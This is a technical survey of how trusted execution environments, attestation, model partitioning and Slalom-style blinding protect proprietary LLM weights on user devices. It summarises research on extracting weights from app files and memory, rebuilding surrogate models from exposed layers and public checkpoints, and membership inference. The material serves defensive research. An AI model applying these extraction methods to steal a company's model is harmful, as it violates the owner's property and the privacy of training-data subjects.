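# Protecting proprietary LLM weights on user devices with trusted execution environments and untrusted GPUs

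## Model weights on a user's device and the hardware that can shield them

A large language model (LLM) consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training that the model combines with its input each time it runs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on. A company that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers and sends out only answers. Once the company installs the model on a customer's phone, laptop or car, the customer physically possesses the weights too. Research on protecting on-device models looks for ways to run the model on the customer's machine while keeping the weights unreadable.

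The model owner is the company that wants to keep its weights secret. The device owner is the user who controls the machine and, in this analysis, the possible attacker. *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, gives the example of an AI service provider that deploys its model at a financial institution.

Companies accept the risk because a local model has advantages over a remote one. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI on phones, cite privacy, since the user's data never leaves the device, as well as shorter delays and offline use. Phone hardware can also now run these models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attributes the demand for local proprietary models to the AI accelerators now in phones and smart assistants. Artificial Analysis' benchmark page *Consumer Inference Systems* covers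 language models that fit in 8 GB on phones with 12 GB of memory. At the upper end, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights, which would take up about 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. The company compressed it to 3.9 GB so that it runs on an iPhone 17 Pro.

The model owner risks losing the investment in the model. Good training data is hard to obtain, and building a model that is both small and accurate takes expertise. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without paying, or sell it. Exposed weights also make it easier to learn about the people whose data the model was trained on.

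### Where plain weights lie open

The easiest place for an attacker to look for model weights is the device's storage. Huang and colleagues describe a tool called Model Extractor, which unpacks a phone app and searches for file extensions used by AI frameworks, such as .tflite. If the developer shipped the model unencrypted, this search is enough to steal it.

Encrypting the file defeats that search, but the weights can still be copied from memory. An ordinary processor can only multiply numbers it can read, so the app has to decrypt the weights before it runs the model. ModelXtractor, another tool in the survey by Huang and colleagues, monitors the running app, finds the memory buffer that holds the decrypted model and copies it. On a machine with a separate graphics processor (GPU), the weights also travel over the PCIe bus, which connects the main processor to the graphics card. Wang and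 colleagues list that bus among the known points of attack.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is too slow for running LLMs on user devices. Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Model Guard*, judged it impractical on phones even for speech recognition, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports a similar conclusion for LLMs that must answer quickly. That leaves hardware that can hold unencrypted weights while preventing the device owner from reading them.

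### Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change its code and data. This is meant to protect them even from the device owner, who controls the operating system and can use it to read an ordinary program's data. Everything outside the TEE, including the operating system and the ordinary GPU, is the untrusted side.

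Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), reached mass-market processors in 2015. A developer splits an application in two and places the part that handles secrets in an enclave, a protected region inside the application's own memory. According to Intel, no outside software can read or write that region, whatever its privilege level. The processor encrypts enclave memory with a key that never leaves the chip and changes at every power cycle, so someone who taps the memory or moves the memory modules to another computer finds only encrypted data. Intel also says that SGX does not address side channels, which leak information indirectly through such things as timing or power use, and that developers must guard against them themselves.

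Arm's TrustZone, the common TEE on phones, divides the whole system into two "worlds". The normal world runs Android or another full operating system and its apps. The secure world runs a small operating system with a few trusted services, such as key management. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains that the hardware separates the two by labelling every memory access as secure or non-secure. Software in the normal world can only issue non-secure accesses. A controller in front of the main memory divides it into regions and blocks any access with the wrong label.

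An SGX machine can run many enclaves, each isolated from the others. TrustZone provides a single TEE per system, which all trusted applications share, and Bayerl and colleagues consider the isolation between those applications weak. SGX also encrypts its memory, whereas TrustZone relies on access control for separation, and Arm warns that attackers can read off-chip memory more easily than on-chip memory.

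TrustZone has an advantage over SGX with hardware outside the processor core. An SGX enclave cannot directly operate other devices, such as the GPU. In a TrustZone system, the GPU sends labelled requests to memory as other components do, and on some chips secure software can set the label. This could allow TrustZone to protect the GPU itself, though most published designs treat the GPU as untrusted. Nvidia builds protection into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but Wang and colleagues do not consider GPU TEEs because they are not widely available.

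### Attestation and the release of the key

A TEE on a customer's device is of little use to the model owner unless the owner can verify remotely that it is genuine and runs the right program. Attestation allows this by having the hardware issue a signed statement identifying the software that runs in the TEE. The statement includes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code that the TEE has loaded and changes if the code changes.

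*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the attestation exchange for SGX. The remote party sends the enclave a fresh random number, so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer. The enclave assembles a report containing its measurement and a public key. Intel's quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with a device-specific private key. The remote party then verifies the signature, originally through a service that Intel runs and in a later scheme through the remote party's own servers. Because the signed report contains the enclave's public key, the remote party can now open an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, where the device owner cannot read the data. The channel's confidentiality depends on the signing key staying secret.

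TrustZone on phones has no such mechanism built in, as Ménétrey and colleagues point out. Researchers and phone makers have added their own. These require a chip with its own secret key, a good source of randomness and a secure start-up procedure.

Protecting a machine-learning model from the customer is by now a textbook use of attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, include it among their reference cases. In their scheme the manufacturer's server assesses the device and, if satisfied, releases either the model or the key to a model that the device already holds in encrypted form. Spelled out for a whole model inside a TEE, the deployment runs as follows:

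1. The model owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the device, which can keep the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
2. The device loads the program that will run the model into the TEE, and the hardware measures the program and signs the result.
3. The model owner's server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If both are right, it sends the decryption key over the channel into the TEE.
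4. The TEE decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model on the user's input.
5. The output leaves the TEE. The weights do not.

The program in step 2 can be public. Intel cautions developers that anyone can disassemble an enclave file, so the code cannot contain secrets, and the enclave has to receive them after attestation.

Bayerl and colleagues built this system for phones in 2020, on a research architecture that adds separate enclaves to TrustZone. After the enclave is attested, the vendor encrypts the model with a key derived from the enclave's public key and a random number. The key is used only for that enclave and that version of the model. When a licence runs out, the vendor stops sending the key, and the enclave can no longer decrypt the model file on the device. The random number also stops a user from going back to an older version. Their prototype ran the whole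 model inside the enclave and recognized spoken keywords in real time on a development board.

Samsung offers app developers a commercial tool that follows similar steps. It encrypts a model and binds it to a policy file listing the apps that may use it. A small program in TrustZone holds the decryption keys, which Samsung's key server sends only to devices that have presented a valid attestation.

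### Why a whole LLM strains a TEE

Keyword recognition needs a small model. An LLM runs into the limits of the TEE on two counts, memory and speed.

The consumer version of SGX sets aside 128 MB of protected memory, of which enclaves can typically use about 93.5 MB. Phone makers usually give TrustZone's secure world only some tens of megabytes. Even PrismML's extremely compressed 3.9 GB model is about 30 times the size of the SGX reserve. An enclave can exceed its limit by moving pages of memory in and out, but this slows access, especially for LLMs. A conventional LLM uses nearly all its weights for every token, the word or word fragment that it produces at each step, so the enclave would have to bring in almost the entire model from ordinary memory each time. Server processors from 2021 raise the SGX limit to 512 GB but protect less well against physical tampering, and few customers have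 a server at home.

Even with more memory, a TEE of this kind would still be slow because it runs on the main processor, which lacks a GPU's matrix throughput. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) lists this as one cause of the high overhead, along with the use of trusted memory and the movement of data. When Wang and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-weight model entirely inside SGX, it took more than five times as long as a version that sent its heavy matrix multiplications to a GPU.

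The structure of the model determines which products require heavy computation. An LLM is a stack of transformer blocks, and each block performs three classes of operation. Let n be the width of the weight matrices, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and let l be the sequence length, which is the number of tokens processed together. Wang and colleagues report the shares of computation below, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what belongs to each class.

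| Class of operation | What it contains | Private weights | Cost grows as | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | The matrices that prepare the input to attention and process its output, and the large feed-forward matrices | Nearly all | n²l | about 66% |
| Attention products | Products between tokens, which determine how much each token draws on the others | None | nl² | about 25% |
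| Light remainder | Normalization, simple nonlinear functions, additions | Hardly any | mostly nl | under 8% |

These shares are only typical values because they depend on sequence length. Doubling the length doubles the work in the linear layers and quadruples the work in the attention products, so attention takes a larger share in long texts. At any length, the linear layers contain the proprietary weights and account for a large part of the computation. They multiply their input by a weight matrix, an operation well suited to a GPU but poorly suited to a TEE.

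Multiplying an input by a weight matrix takes far more computation than rescaling the output. For one token (l = 1) and a square matrix with n = 4,096, the input and output are each a row of 4,096 numbers. Each output number needs 4,096 multiplications, which makes 16,777,216 in all. Rescaling the output afterwards needs one multiplication per number, or 4,096 in all. The matrix multiplication therefore needs 4,096 times as many multiplications as the rescaling, and the ratio stays the same for any number of tokens because both counts grow in proportion to l. At 16 bits per weight, the matrix takes up roughly 33 MB, so the usable memory of a consumer SGX enclave would hold two of the hundreds of matrices in a full LLM.

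Offloading exploits this gap. The TEE sends the heavy computations, typically the linear layers and attention products, to the untrusted GPU, takes back the results, and does the lighter work itself. A design that splits a model this way is called a TEE-shielded partition. Because the device owner can read whatever reaches the GPU, many designs use weight obfuscation, which applies a secret, reversible change to each weight matrix before the GPU sees it. The TEE then corrects for the change afterwards.

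The layer should compute XW, where X is the input and W is the weight matrix. The GPU multiplies X by a disguised version of W, and the TEE corrects the result to recover XW. The correction must take far less computation than the multiplication, or offloading is pointless. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the most obvious disguise, a mask R filled with random numbers. The GPU computes X(W + R), and the TEE must subtract XR. This hides W well, but R is as large as W and has no pattern to exploit. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the TEE needs 16,777,216 multiplications per row of X to find XR, as many as it would need to compute XW itself. A practical disguise therefore needs some structure that lets the TEE remove it with little computation, but an attacker may be able to exploit that same structure.

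### What the attacker can do

A claim that a partition is secure is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. Papers on weight obfuscation assume much the same attacker, and Zhou and colleagues give a recent version. Their device owner is "honest-but-curious", meaning that the device follows the protocol and returns correct results, but its owner records everything outside the TEE, including each disguised matrix, each input that the TEE releases to the GPU and each product that the GPU computes. Many designs use key refresh, which periodically replaces the secret transformation, so the attacker may collect several disguised versions of the same weights.

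Training an LLM from scratch is so expensive that most private models are public checkpoints (openly available models) that a company has fine-tuned on its own data. The attacker can identify the checkpoint with known fingerprinting methods and download it. The attacker can also query the installed model and record its answers, and is usually assumed to have a set of labelled examples smaller than 1% of the original training set.

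Users can observe their own machines without special access, so this part of the threat model is realistic. Huang and colleagues also judge attacks on running models practical when attackers use their own devices. The honesty assumption favours the defence more. It fits a bank under contract better than a hobbyist who controls a phone's operating system and can return false results to the TEE, so some designs add a separate check on the GPU's work. The attacks on weight obfuscation rely heavily on the public checkpoint. Wang and colleagues concede that lighter obfuscation may be enough for a model trained from scratch, which has no related public model to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE from their threat model.

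An attacker of this kind wants a surrogate model, a copy that performs the same task about as well as the victim model (the private model under attack), even if its weights are not exact. The attack's success can be judged against two levels of surrogate accuracy: the white-box level, reached when the weights are fully exposed, and the black-box level, reached when the whole model is hidden and the attacker can only query it. A partition's protection ranges from none, if the surrogate reaches the white-box level, to perfect, if it stays at the black-box level.

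Wang and colleagues measured both levels for four models on seven datasets of text and images, with the attacker's data held below 1% of the training set. On average the white-box level was 1.70 times the black-box level. The distance varied widely with the task:

| Victim model and task | White-box level | Black-box level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Base, sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.28% | 48.85% |
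| GPT2-XL, the same task | 94.95% | 66.97% |
| BERT-Base, spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.80% | 75.36% |
| ViT-Base, images in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 92.76% | 44.08% |

When the weights were hidden, the surrogate of GPT2-Base did no better than chance on the sentiment task, which has two possible answers. On the duplicate-question task, the attacker got three in four answers right after a few queries, and full access to the weights added only 15 percentage points. The models are small by 2026 standards, the largest having 1.5 billion weights. The tests are classification tasks with a single right answer, so they do not measure how well an attacker could copy an assistant that writes and reasons at length.

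A partition that fully meets its target of black-box protection still leaves one kind of theft possible. An attacker can collect many of the victim model's answers and train a surrogate on them without seeing any weights. Wang and colleagues exclude this attack from the goals of a partition because it works just as well against a model on the owner's own server. The TEE is meant to remove the extra exposure that comes from installing the model on a device, so that attackers have to use this slower, more laborious method instead of an easier one.

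A model on a user's device is somewhat more exposed to repeated queries than one on a server. A company can count the queries that reach its server and cut off a customer who sends millions. In the system of Bayerl and colleagues, once the enclave has the key, it answers queries without contacting the vendor, because the model is meant to work offline. Samsung's policy file restricts which apps may use a model, but it does not by itself stop a device owner from querying the model repeatedly through an allowed app.

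## DarkneTZ and TEESlice, which shield only part of the model

The simplest TEE-shielded partition puts a few layers of a model in the TEE and runs the rest unprotected, with their weights unchanged. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) does this on phone-class hardware with Arm's TrustZone. The TEE on its test board had about 16 MB of memory, enough for only a few layers of a typical image-recognition network.

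DarkneTZ was designed mainly to defend against membership inference attacks, not the theft of weights. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model works out whether a particular record, such as one person's photograph, was in its training data. The last layers of a network reveal the most about individual training records, so DarkneTZ starts with the last layer and shields backwards from there.

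### One forward pass across the boundary

A neural network computes its layers in order. Layer i multiplies the activation from the layer before it by a weight matrix, adds a set of constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function f:

aᵢ = f(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The model owner chooses a layer k after which to split the network. An ordinary app loads layers 1 to k into normal memory. It passes the remaining layers, still encrypted, to a program in TrustZone, which decrypts them with a key stored there. When the user submits an image, the computation runs as follows:

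1. The app computes layers 1 to k. The device owner can read all their weights and activations.
2. The app writes the activation aₖ to a buffer that both worlds can access, and calls the TrustZone program.
3. The program copies aₖ into secure memory and computes the remaining layers there.
4. The program returns the prediction through the shared buffer. It can return only the most likely category and withhold the detailed scores, which help a membership attack.

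DarkneTZ runs both the shielded and open layers on the main processor, though Mo and colleagues say the open layers could run on a GPU. Shielding only the last layer added about 3% to the processor time for a prediction. Shielding as many layers as the secure memory could hold made a single prediction take up to ten times as long. Most of that increase came from starting the TrustZone program, which a device needs to do only once for a series of predictions.

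DarkneTZ worked well against membership inference, the attack it was tested against. Hiding the last layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, reduced the attack's precision from 84.7% to 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference.

### Five ways to choose what to shield

Other researchers chose different parts of the network to shield. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed designs published from 2018 to 2023, sorted the relevant ones into five groups and tested one from each. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the study and explained the reasoning behind the designs.

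| Part kept in the TEE | Design and setting tested | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers, near the output | DarkneTZ, last layer | They reveal the most about individual training records |
| Shallow layers, near the input | Serdab, first four layers | Their activations allow an observer to reconstruct the user's input |
| Intermediate layers | SOTER, a random 20% of layers | The TEE can disguise the other layers by multiplying their weights by a secret number, and cheaply undo the effect on the output |
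| Large-magnitude weights | Magnitude, the largest 1% of weights | A model fails badly if a few important weights are disturbed |
| Nonlinear layers, with the rest obfuscated | ShadowNet, all nonlinear layers | They need little computation but are hard to disguise, whereas a linear layer can be transformed and its output corrected |

The reasons for the first two choices have little to do with stealing a model. Serdab was designed for users who send private data to an untrusted server. On a customer's device, the possible attacker already knows the input and wants the weights. A layer that reveals nothing about the input or the training records can still help someone copy the model.

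### Rebuilding the model from its exposed parts

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker one resource that earlier evaluations had left out, the public checkpoint. Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the victim model's architecture and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. The attacker copies every exposed weight from the victim model into the same position in the public model. The hidden positions keep their public values.
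3. The attacker queries the victim model and trains the combined model on its answers, using less than 1% as many examples as the original training set.

DarkneTZ leaves the attacker little to learn because it exposes all the earlier layers, which are already adjusted to the private task. The attacker has to relearn only the last layer, which in an image classifier turns the features found by earlier layers into a score for each category. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the limit still allows almost 500 queries.

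Li and colleagues ran the attack on 20 combinations of five image classifiers and four datasets. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy for one combination, which uses ResNet18, and its average accuracy across all 20 as a multiple of the black-box level.

| Protection | ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average multiple of black-box level |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box level) | 81.63% | 4.57 |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 4.56 |
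| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 4.27 |
| SOTER | 79.28% | 4.20 |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 4.10 |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 3.85 |
| Whole model hidden (black-box level) | 15.41% | 1.00 |

Magnitude, the best design on average, still let the attacker get much closer to the white-box level than to the black-box level. ShadowNet, which transforms and reorders the weights of its offloaded layers, gave almost no protection because the attacker could use the public model to recover 95% of the obfuscated weights.

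DarkneTZ also failed against membership inference, the attack it was built to stop. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attack was correct 81.10% of the time with DarkneTZ and 82.75% with no protection. Mo and colleagues had tested an attacker who examined the exposed layers without the last layer. The new attacker rebuilt the missing layer, then tested for membership on the complete surrogate.

The attack depends on the attacker finding a public checkpoint. Without one, the attacker would have to train replacements for the shielded weights from scratch with the same few queries.

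### Why no cheap split is safe for every model

The obvious response is to shield more of the model. Zhang and colleagues treated this as an optimization problem. Let C be one setting of a partition, such as the number of deep layers in the TEE. Its risk is the surrogate's accuracy, and its cost is the share of the model's arithmetic that runs in the TEE. The best setting is the cheapest one that keeps the surrogate within a small margin Δ of the black-box level:

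choose C to minimize Cost(C), subject to |Risk(C) − Risk(black-box)| < Δ

They repeated the attack for a range of settings. The share of a model's arithmetic that had to run in the TEE to reach black-box protection varied widely. With deep layers shielded, AlexNet needed 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39.44% on two other datasets. Li and colleagues found that the share does not change predictably with model size within a family either. When they shielded the largest weights on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 needed 100% and ResNet34 needed 20.35%.

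A model owner would therefore have to attack every new model at many settings to find a safe one, and a better attack could later make that setting unsafe. The safe settings are also slow. The four adjustable designs needed between 82% and 97% of the arithmetic in the TEE, averaged over the 20 cases. The study assumes a TEE is about 30 times slower than a GPU. At that ratio, a model with 82% of its arithmetic in the TEE would run about 25 times slower than on the GPU alone, not counting the time spent moving data.

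Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of work in these designs, where the owner trains the whole model on private data and then decides which parts to hide. Training can adjust every layer, so private information may be anywhere in the model by the time the owner splits it.

### TEESlice: separating the private part before training

As a remedy, TEESlice splits the model before training instead of after. The model owner uses a public model as the backbone, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds small new layers, called slices, which are the only part trained on the private data. At run time, the slices stay in the TEE. The backbone's linear layers run on the GPU, where an attacker can read their weights, but these are already public.

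The slices have to be numerous enough to learn the task but small enough for the TEE. TEESlice starts with too many and removes those it can do without:

1. It connects nearby backbone layers with slices, each about 18 times smaller than a backbone layer. A slice takes the output of one layer and adds to the input of a later one.
2. It multiplies each slice's output by a number α, which it trains along with the slices. A small α means that the slice has little influence on the result.
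3. If the model's accuracy is within 1% of the original private model's, it removes the slices with the smallest α. It then trains the rest again and repeats the check.

Spreading slices through the network helps preserve accuracy. An earlier design, eNNclave, also used public layers on the GPU but put only a private last layer in the TEE. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its accuracy fell by 34% on average.

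Hiding the slices' weights is not enough if the attacker can see the slices' inputs and outputs. If a slice is a single linear layer with 4,096 inputs, an attacker who records 4,096 linearly independent input vectors and the matching outputs can solve a system of linear equations for all its weights. More complicated slices are also vulnerable, because the attacker can train a copy on the recorded pairs. *VeilTune* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on systems that fine-tune a company's hidden adapter, a small add-on to a model, on a customer's data. The customer trains an adapter with the same structure until its outputs match the values that the system reveals.

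TEESlice therefore hides the activations with a one-time pad, a set of random numbers r used only once. The TEE sends the GPU h + r instead of the activation h. Because the backbone layer g is linear, the GPU's result is g(h) + g(r), and the TEE subtracts g(r) to recover g(h). This technique comes from Slalom, an earlier design for outsourcing matrix products. A separate check detects false results from the GPU.

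Computing g(r) takes as much work as computing g(h). The TEE must do it in advance, while the device is idle, or the model owner must do it elsewhere and send the results. Either way, every use of the model consumes stored values. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* shows that if new pads are generated by combining a small fixed stock, an attacker can exploit the resulting pattern.

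TEESlice came much closer to black-box protection than the earlier designs. Across the 20 cases, the surrogate's accuracy averaged 1.32 times the black-box level. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 it was 10.90%, below the black-box figure. In one of the worst cases, VGG16 (another image classifier) on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 30.87%, compared with 14.62% for a black-box model and 92.95% for a fully exposed one. Part of that gap came from the attacker's starting network, since accuracy fell to 20.69% when the attacker started from VGG16's own architecture instead of the hybrid's. In a separate comparison with 50 to 30,000 queries, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model.

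The hybrid models lost about a third of a percent of their accuracy on average, excluding AlexNet, which gained accuracy from the stronger backbone. But on CIFAR-100, ResNet18 fell from 79.94% to 76.79% and ResNet34 from 81.00% to 76.53%, both well beyond the 1% tolerance.

With TEESlice, the TEE did only 3.44% of the arithmetic on average. On a desktop computer with SGX, TEESlice was 6 to 56 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave. ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 processed 46.63 images per second with TEESlice, compared with 7.67 in the enclave and 288.56 on an unprotected GPU. A faster GPU would barely help, because the GPU accounted for less than 3% of TEESlice's running time. The slices took about 40%, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 36%, and the backbone's nonlinear layers in the TEE took 21%.

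### LoRA adapters as the private part of an LLM

Many companies already fine-tune LLMs in a way that suits TEESlice. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the public weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then computes

XW + XAB

For an n × n matrix W, A is n × r and B is r × n, where r is a small number called the rank. Together, A and B form an adapter. For n = 4,096 and r = 4, W has 16,777,216 weights and the adapter has 32,768, which is 512 times fewer. Computation falls by the same factor if the TEE multiplies X by A and then by B. An LLM with 32 blocks and two such adapters in each would have about 2.1 million private weights, or 4.2 MB at 16 bits per weight. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts TrustZone's secure memory at 10 to 32 MB, so the adapters alone would fit in a phone's secure memory, but the TEESlice image models, which used 32 to 64 MB of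 enclave memory, would not.

For each adapted layer, the TEE hides X with a one-time pad and sends it to the GPU, which multiplies it by the public W. The TEE removes the effect of the pad to get XW, computes XAB itself and adds the two. The model owner has to keep the adapter separate from W. Adding AB to W before installation would make the model faster, but the device owner could then subtract the public W and obtain AB.

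Training a separate α for each adapter is difficult in large models, so Li and colleagues adapted TEESlice to LoRA by removing the adapters whose weights have the smallest total magnitude. The remaining adapters accounted for 0.089% of the arithmetic on average, with a relative accuracy loss of 0.235%. Although the paper presents this as a test on large language models, the models tested were vision transformers, which share the transformer architecture but classify images.

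The 0.089% also leaves out a problem with attention. The pad works for XW because W is known in advance. In attention, the model multiplies two activations, q and k, that both depend on the user's input. If the TEE hides them with pads s and t, the GPU computes

(q + s)(k + t) = qk + qt + sk + st

The TEE can prepare only st beforehand. Computing qt and sk takes at least as much work as the original multiplication, so offloading saves no work. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention modules with a linear version that multiplies activations by fixed weights. This reduces accuracy, so the number of modules to replace is chosen during training. The replacement may also weaken the protection, because if the new weights are trained on private data, placing them on the GPU exposes private weights again.

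### SecureInfer and AegisGuard

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) applied the approach to a language model. They put the parts they considered sensitive, including the attention projections, feed-forward layers and LoRA adapters, in an SGX enclave. The GPU handled other matrix operations on encrypted data. Their prototype, a four-layer version of Meta's LLaMA-2, produced 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 when the same model ran entirely in the TEE and 17.40 when it ran on an unprotected GPU.

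It is hard to tell how much of this speed an adapter-only partition would achieve, because SecureInfer also shields the attention projections and feed-forward layers, which contain most of an LLM's weights. The paper is also inconsistent about the nonlinear functions, which are in the enclave in its summary but on the GPU in its detailed list.

The security test provides little evidence about the partition's security. Nayan and colleagues tested an attacker who only queries the model and trains a copy on its answers, not one who reads the GPU's memory, as a device owner can. With the defence on, the copy matched 56.4% of the victim model's tokens. This attack works the same way wherever the weights are stored, so the improvement must come from the other part of the defence, small random changes to the model's output.

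*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the delay caused by the partition. If every adapter is in the TEE, activations have to cross between the TEE and the rest of the device many times for each token. *AegisGuard* shields only the adapters that would help a thief most and runs the others on the GPU. To choose which adapters to shield, it adds random noise to the model during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to rank the adapters by their effect on model theft. It then prunes the selected adapters, which reduces the memory they need and the amount of data that crosses the boundary.

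Surrogates of models protected by AegisGuard reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the whole model was hidden. Compared with the best earlier partitions, AegisGuard cut the delay by a factor of two to three and used a quarter of the TEE memory.

AegisGuard gains this speed by giving up TEESlice's simplest guarantee. In TEESlice, every weight on the GPU is public, so analyzing those weights cannot reveal private information. AegisGuard leaves some privately trained adapters exposed on the GPU because tests indicate that they are of little use to an attacker. DarkneTZ and Magnitude relied on the same kind of evidence, which a stronger attack later undermined. AegisGuard's evidence is better because it measures the effect on theft directly, but its ranking could still fail against an attack that the owner did not test.

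### Special training and the need for a public backbone

A company cannot apply TEESlice to a model it has already fine-tuned in full and has to train again from the public backbone. Zhang and colleagues kept the total training time the same as the original model's by dividing it equally between the first round of slices and the pruning. The change is smaller for a company that already uses LoRA, because its private weights are separate from the start.

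Some designs avoid retraining. *LoREnc* (2026) protects both a finished model and its LoRA adapters by securing a subset of the weights and keeping the keys for restoring them in hardware such as a TEE. It aims for practical resistance to known methods of recovering weights but does not promise that recovery is impossible, so a company that chooses it again depends on how well the defence has been tested.

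A more serious limitation is that TEESlice needs a public backbone. It protects only what the company added to a public model, so the company must be willing to give away the rest. This suits a bank's document classifier built on an open model. *CoreGuard* (2024) objects that shielding only the adapters works mainly for models built for a specific task. A developer that has trained its own general-purpose LLM has invested mainly in the large matrices that TEESlice would leave unprotected. The developer could use a public model as the backbone instead, but small adapters would then have to supply everything that makes its own model better. To keep its own model and still use an ordinary GPU, the developer has to disguise the large matrices.

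## Slalom and the safe outsourcing of matrix products to a GPU

A design that sends disguised weight matrices to the GPU also needs to send the inputs safely and check the results. Most later designs take both methods from Slalom. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) covers a different setting, in which a customer sends private data to a cloud server with a TEE. The server's operator may know the model, but should not learn the data or be able to falsify the answer.

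Slalom has the GPU compute all the linear layers and the TEE compute the nonlinear functions between them. In VGG16, these functions account for about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread. The TEE also has to hide each input before sending it to the GPU and check each product the GPU returns.

### Blinding the input

The TEE hides each input X with the one-time pad that TEESlice later adopted. The TEE draws a random R and computes RW beforehand, sends X + R to the GPU, and subtracts RW from the result. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so each result is reduced to its remainder after division by p.

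Take p = 97, X = (2, 3), R = (50, 90) and a matrix W with rows (1, 4) and (2, 1). The TEE prepares

RW = (50·1 + 90·2, 50·4 + 90·1) = (230, 290) = (36, 96) modulo 97.

It then sends X + R = (52, 93), and the GPU computes

(X + R)W = (52·1 + 93·2, 52·4 + 93·1) = (238, 301) = (44, 10) modulo 97.

The TEE subtracts (36, 96) and gets (8, −86), which is (8, 11) modulo 97. Multiplying X by W directly gives the same answer.

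The GPU's owner learns nothing about X from the pair (52, 93), because for every possible X, exactly one R would have produced that pair, and all values of R are equally likely.

This argument works only with a finite set of numbers. Nobody can draw a number uniformly from all the real numbers, and a pad from a limited range leaks information. If R lies between 0 and 100 and the GPU receives 101, X must be at least 1. Floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks usually use, also rounds after each step, so subtracting RW would not give exactly XW.

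Slalom therefore multiplies every weight and input by 2⁸ and rounds to an integer. It uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, which is larger than any value that arises in the networks tested. The rounding slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet50.

### Freivalds' check

The GPU's owner could return a false product. To catch this, Slalom uses a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The TEE draws a secret random vector s and computes Ws in advance. When it has recovered a result Y, which should equal XW, it tests whether

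Y·s = X·(Ws).

In the example, let s = (1, 2). Then Ws = (1·1 + 4·2, 2·1 + 1·2) = (9, 4). The right side is 2·9 + 3·4 = 30, and the correct answer (8, 11) gives 8·1 + 11·2 = 30 on the left. Suppose the GPU returns (44, 11) instead of (44, 10). The TEE then recovers (8, 12), which gives 8·1 + 12·2 = 32 on the left, and rejects the result because 32 does not equal 30.

Some wrong answers, such as (10, 10), also give 30 and pass the check. But the GPU's owner does not know s, and any particular wrong answer passes for only 1 in 97 choices of s. In general, if the TEE draws each entry of s from a set of N values, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/N. Slalom draws from about a million values and runs the check twice, so the chance is about 1 in 2⁴⁰ per layer. For a network of 50 layers, the chance of accepting any wrong result is at most about 1 in 22 billion.

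For one token and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16,777,216 for the product itself. The TEE also only needs to hold s and Ws, not W, which reduces the memory for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

Each pad R must be used only once. The GPU receives X + R, so if two inputs shared a pad, it could compute the difference between them by subtracting one message from the other. The vector s stays inside the TEE, so it can be reused for many layers and inputs. Using it n times multiplies the chance of missing an error by at most n.

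### Measured speed-ups

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and an Nvidia Titan XP graphics card. The table gives the number of images processed per second as a multiple of the number the enclave processed alone.

| Network | Check only | Pad only | Pad and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, with some nonlinear functions removed | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
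| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | not given | 4.4–9.0 |

MobileNet gains least because its layers are designed to use as little computation as possible, which leaves less work to offload. VGG16 gains most, partly because at 500 MB it exceeds the enclave's memory, so the baseline enclave spends much of its time moving pages. The ResNet figures with the pad come from a preliminary version that did the right amount of computation but lacked properly constructed values of RW.

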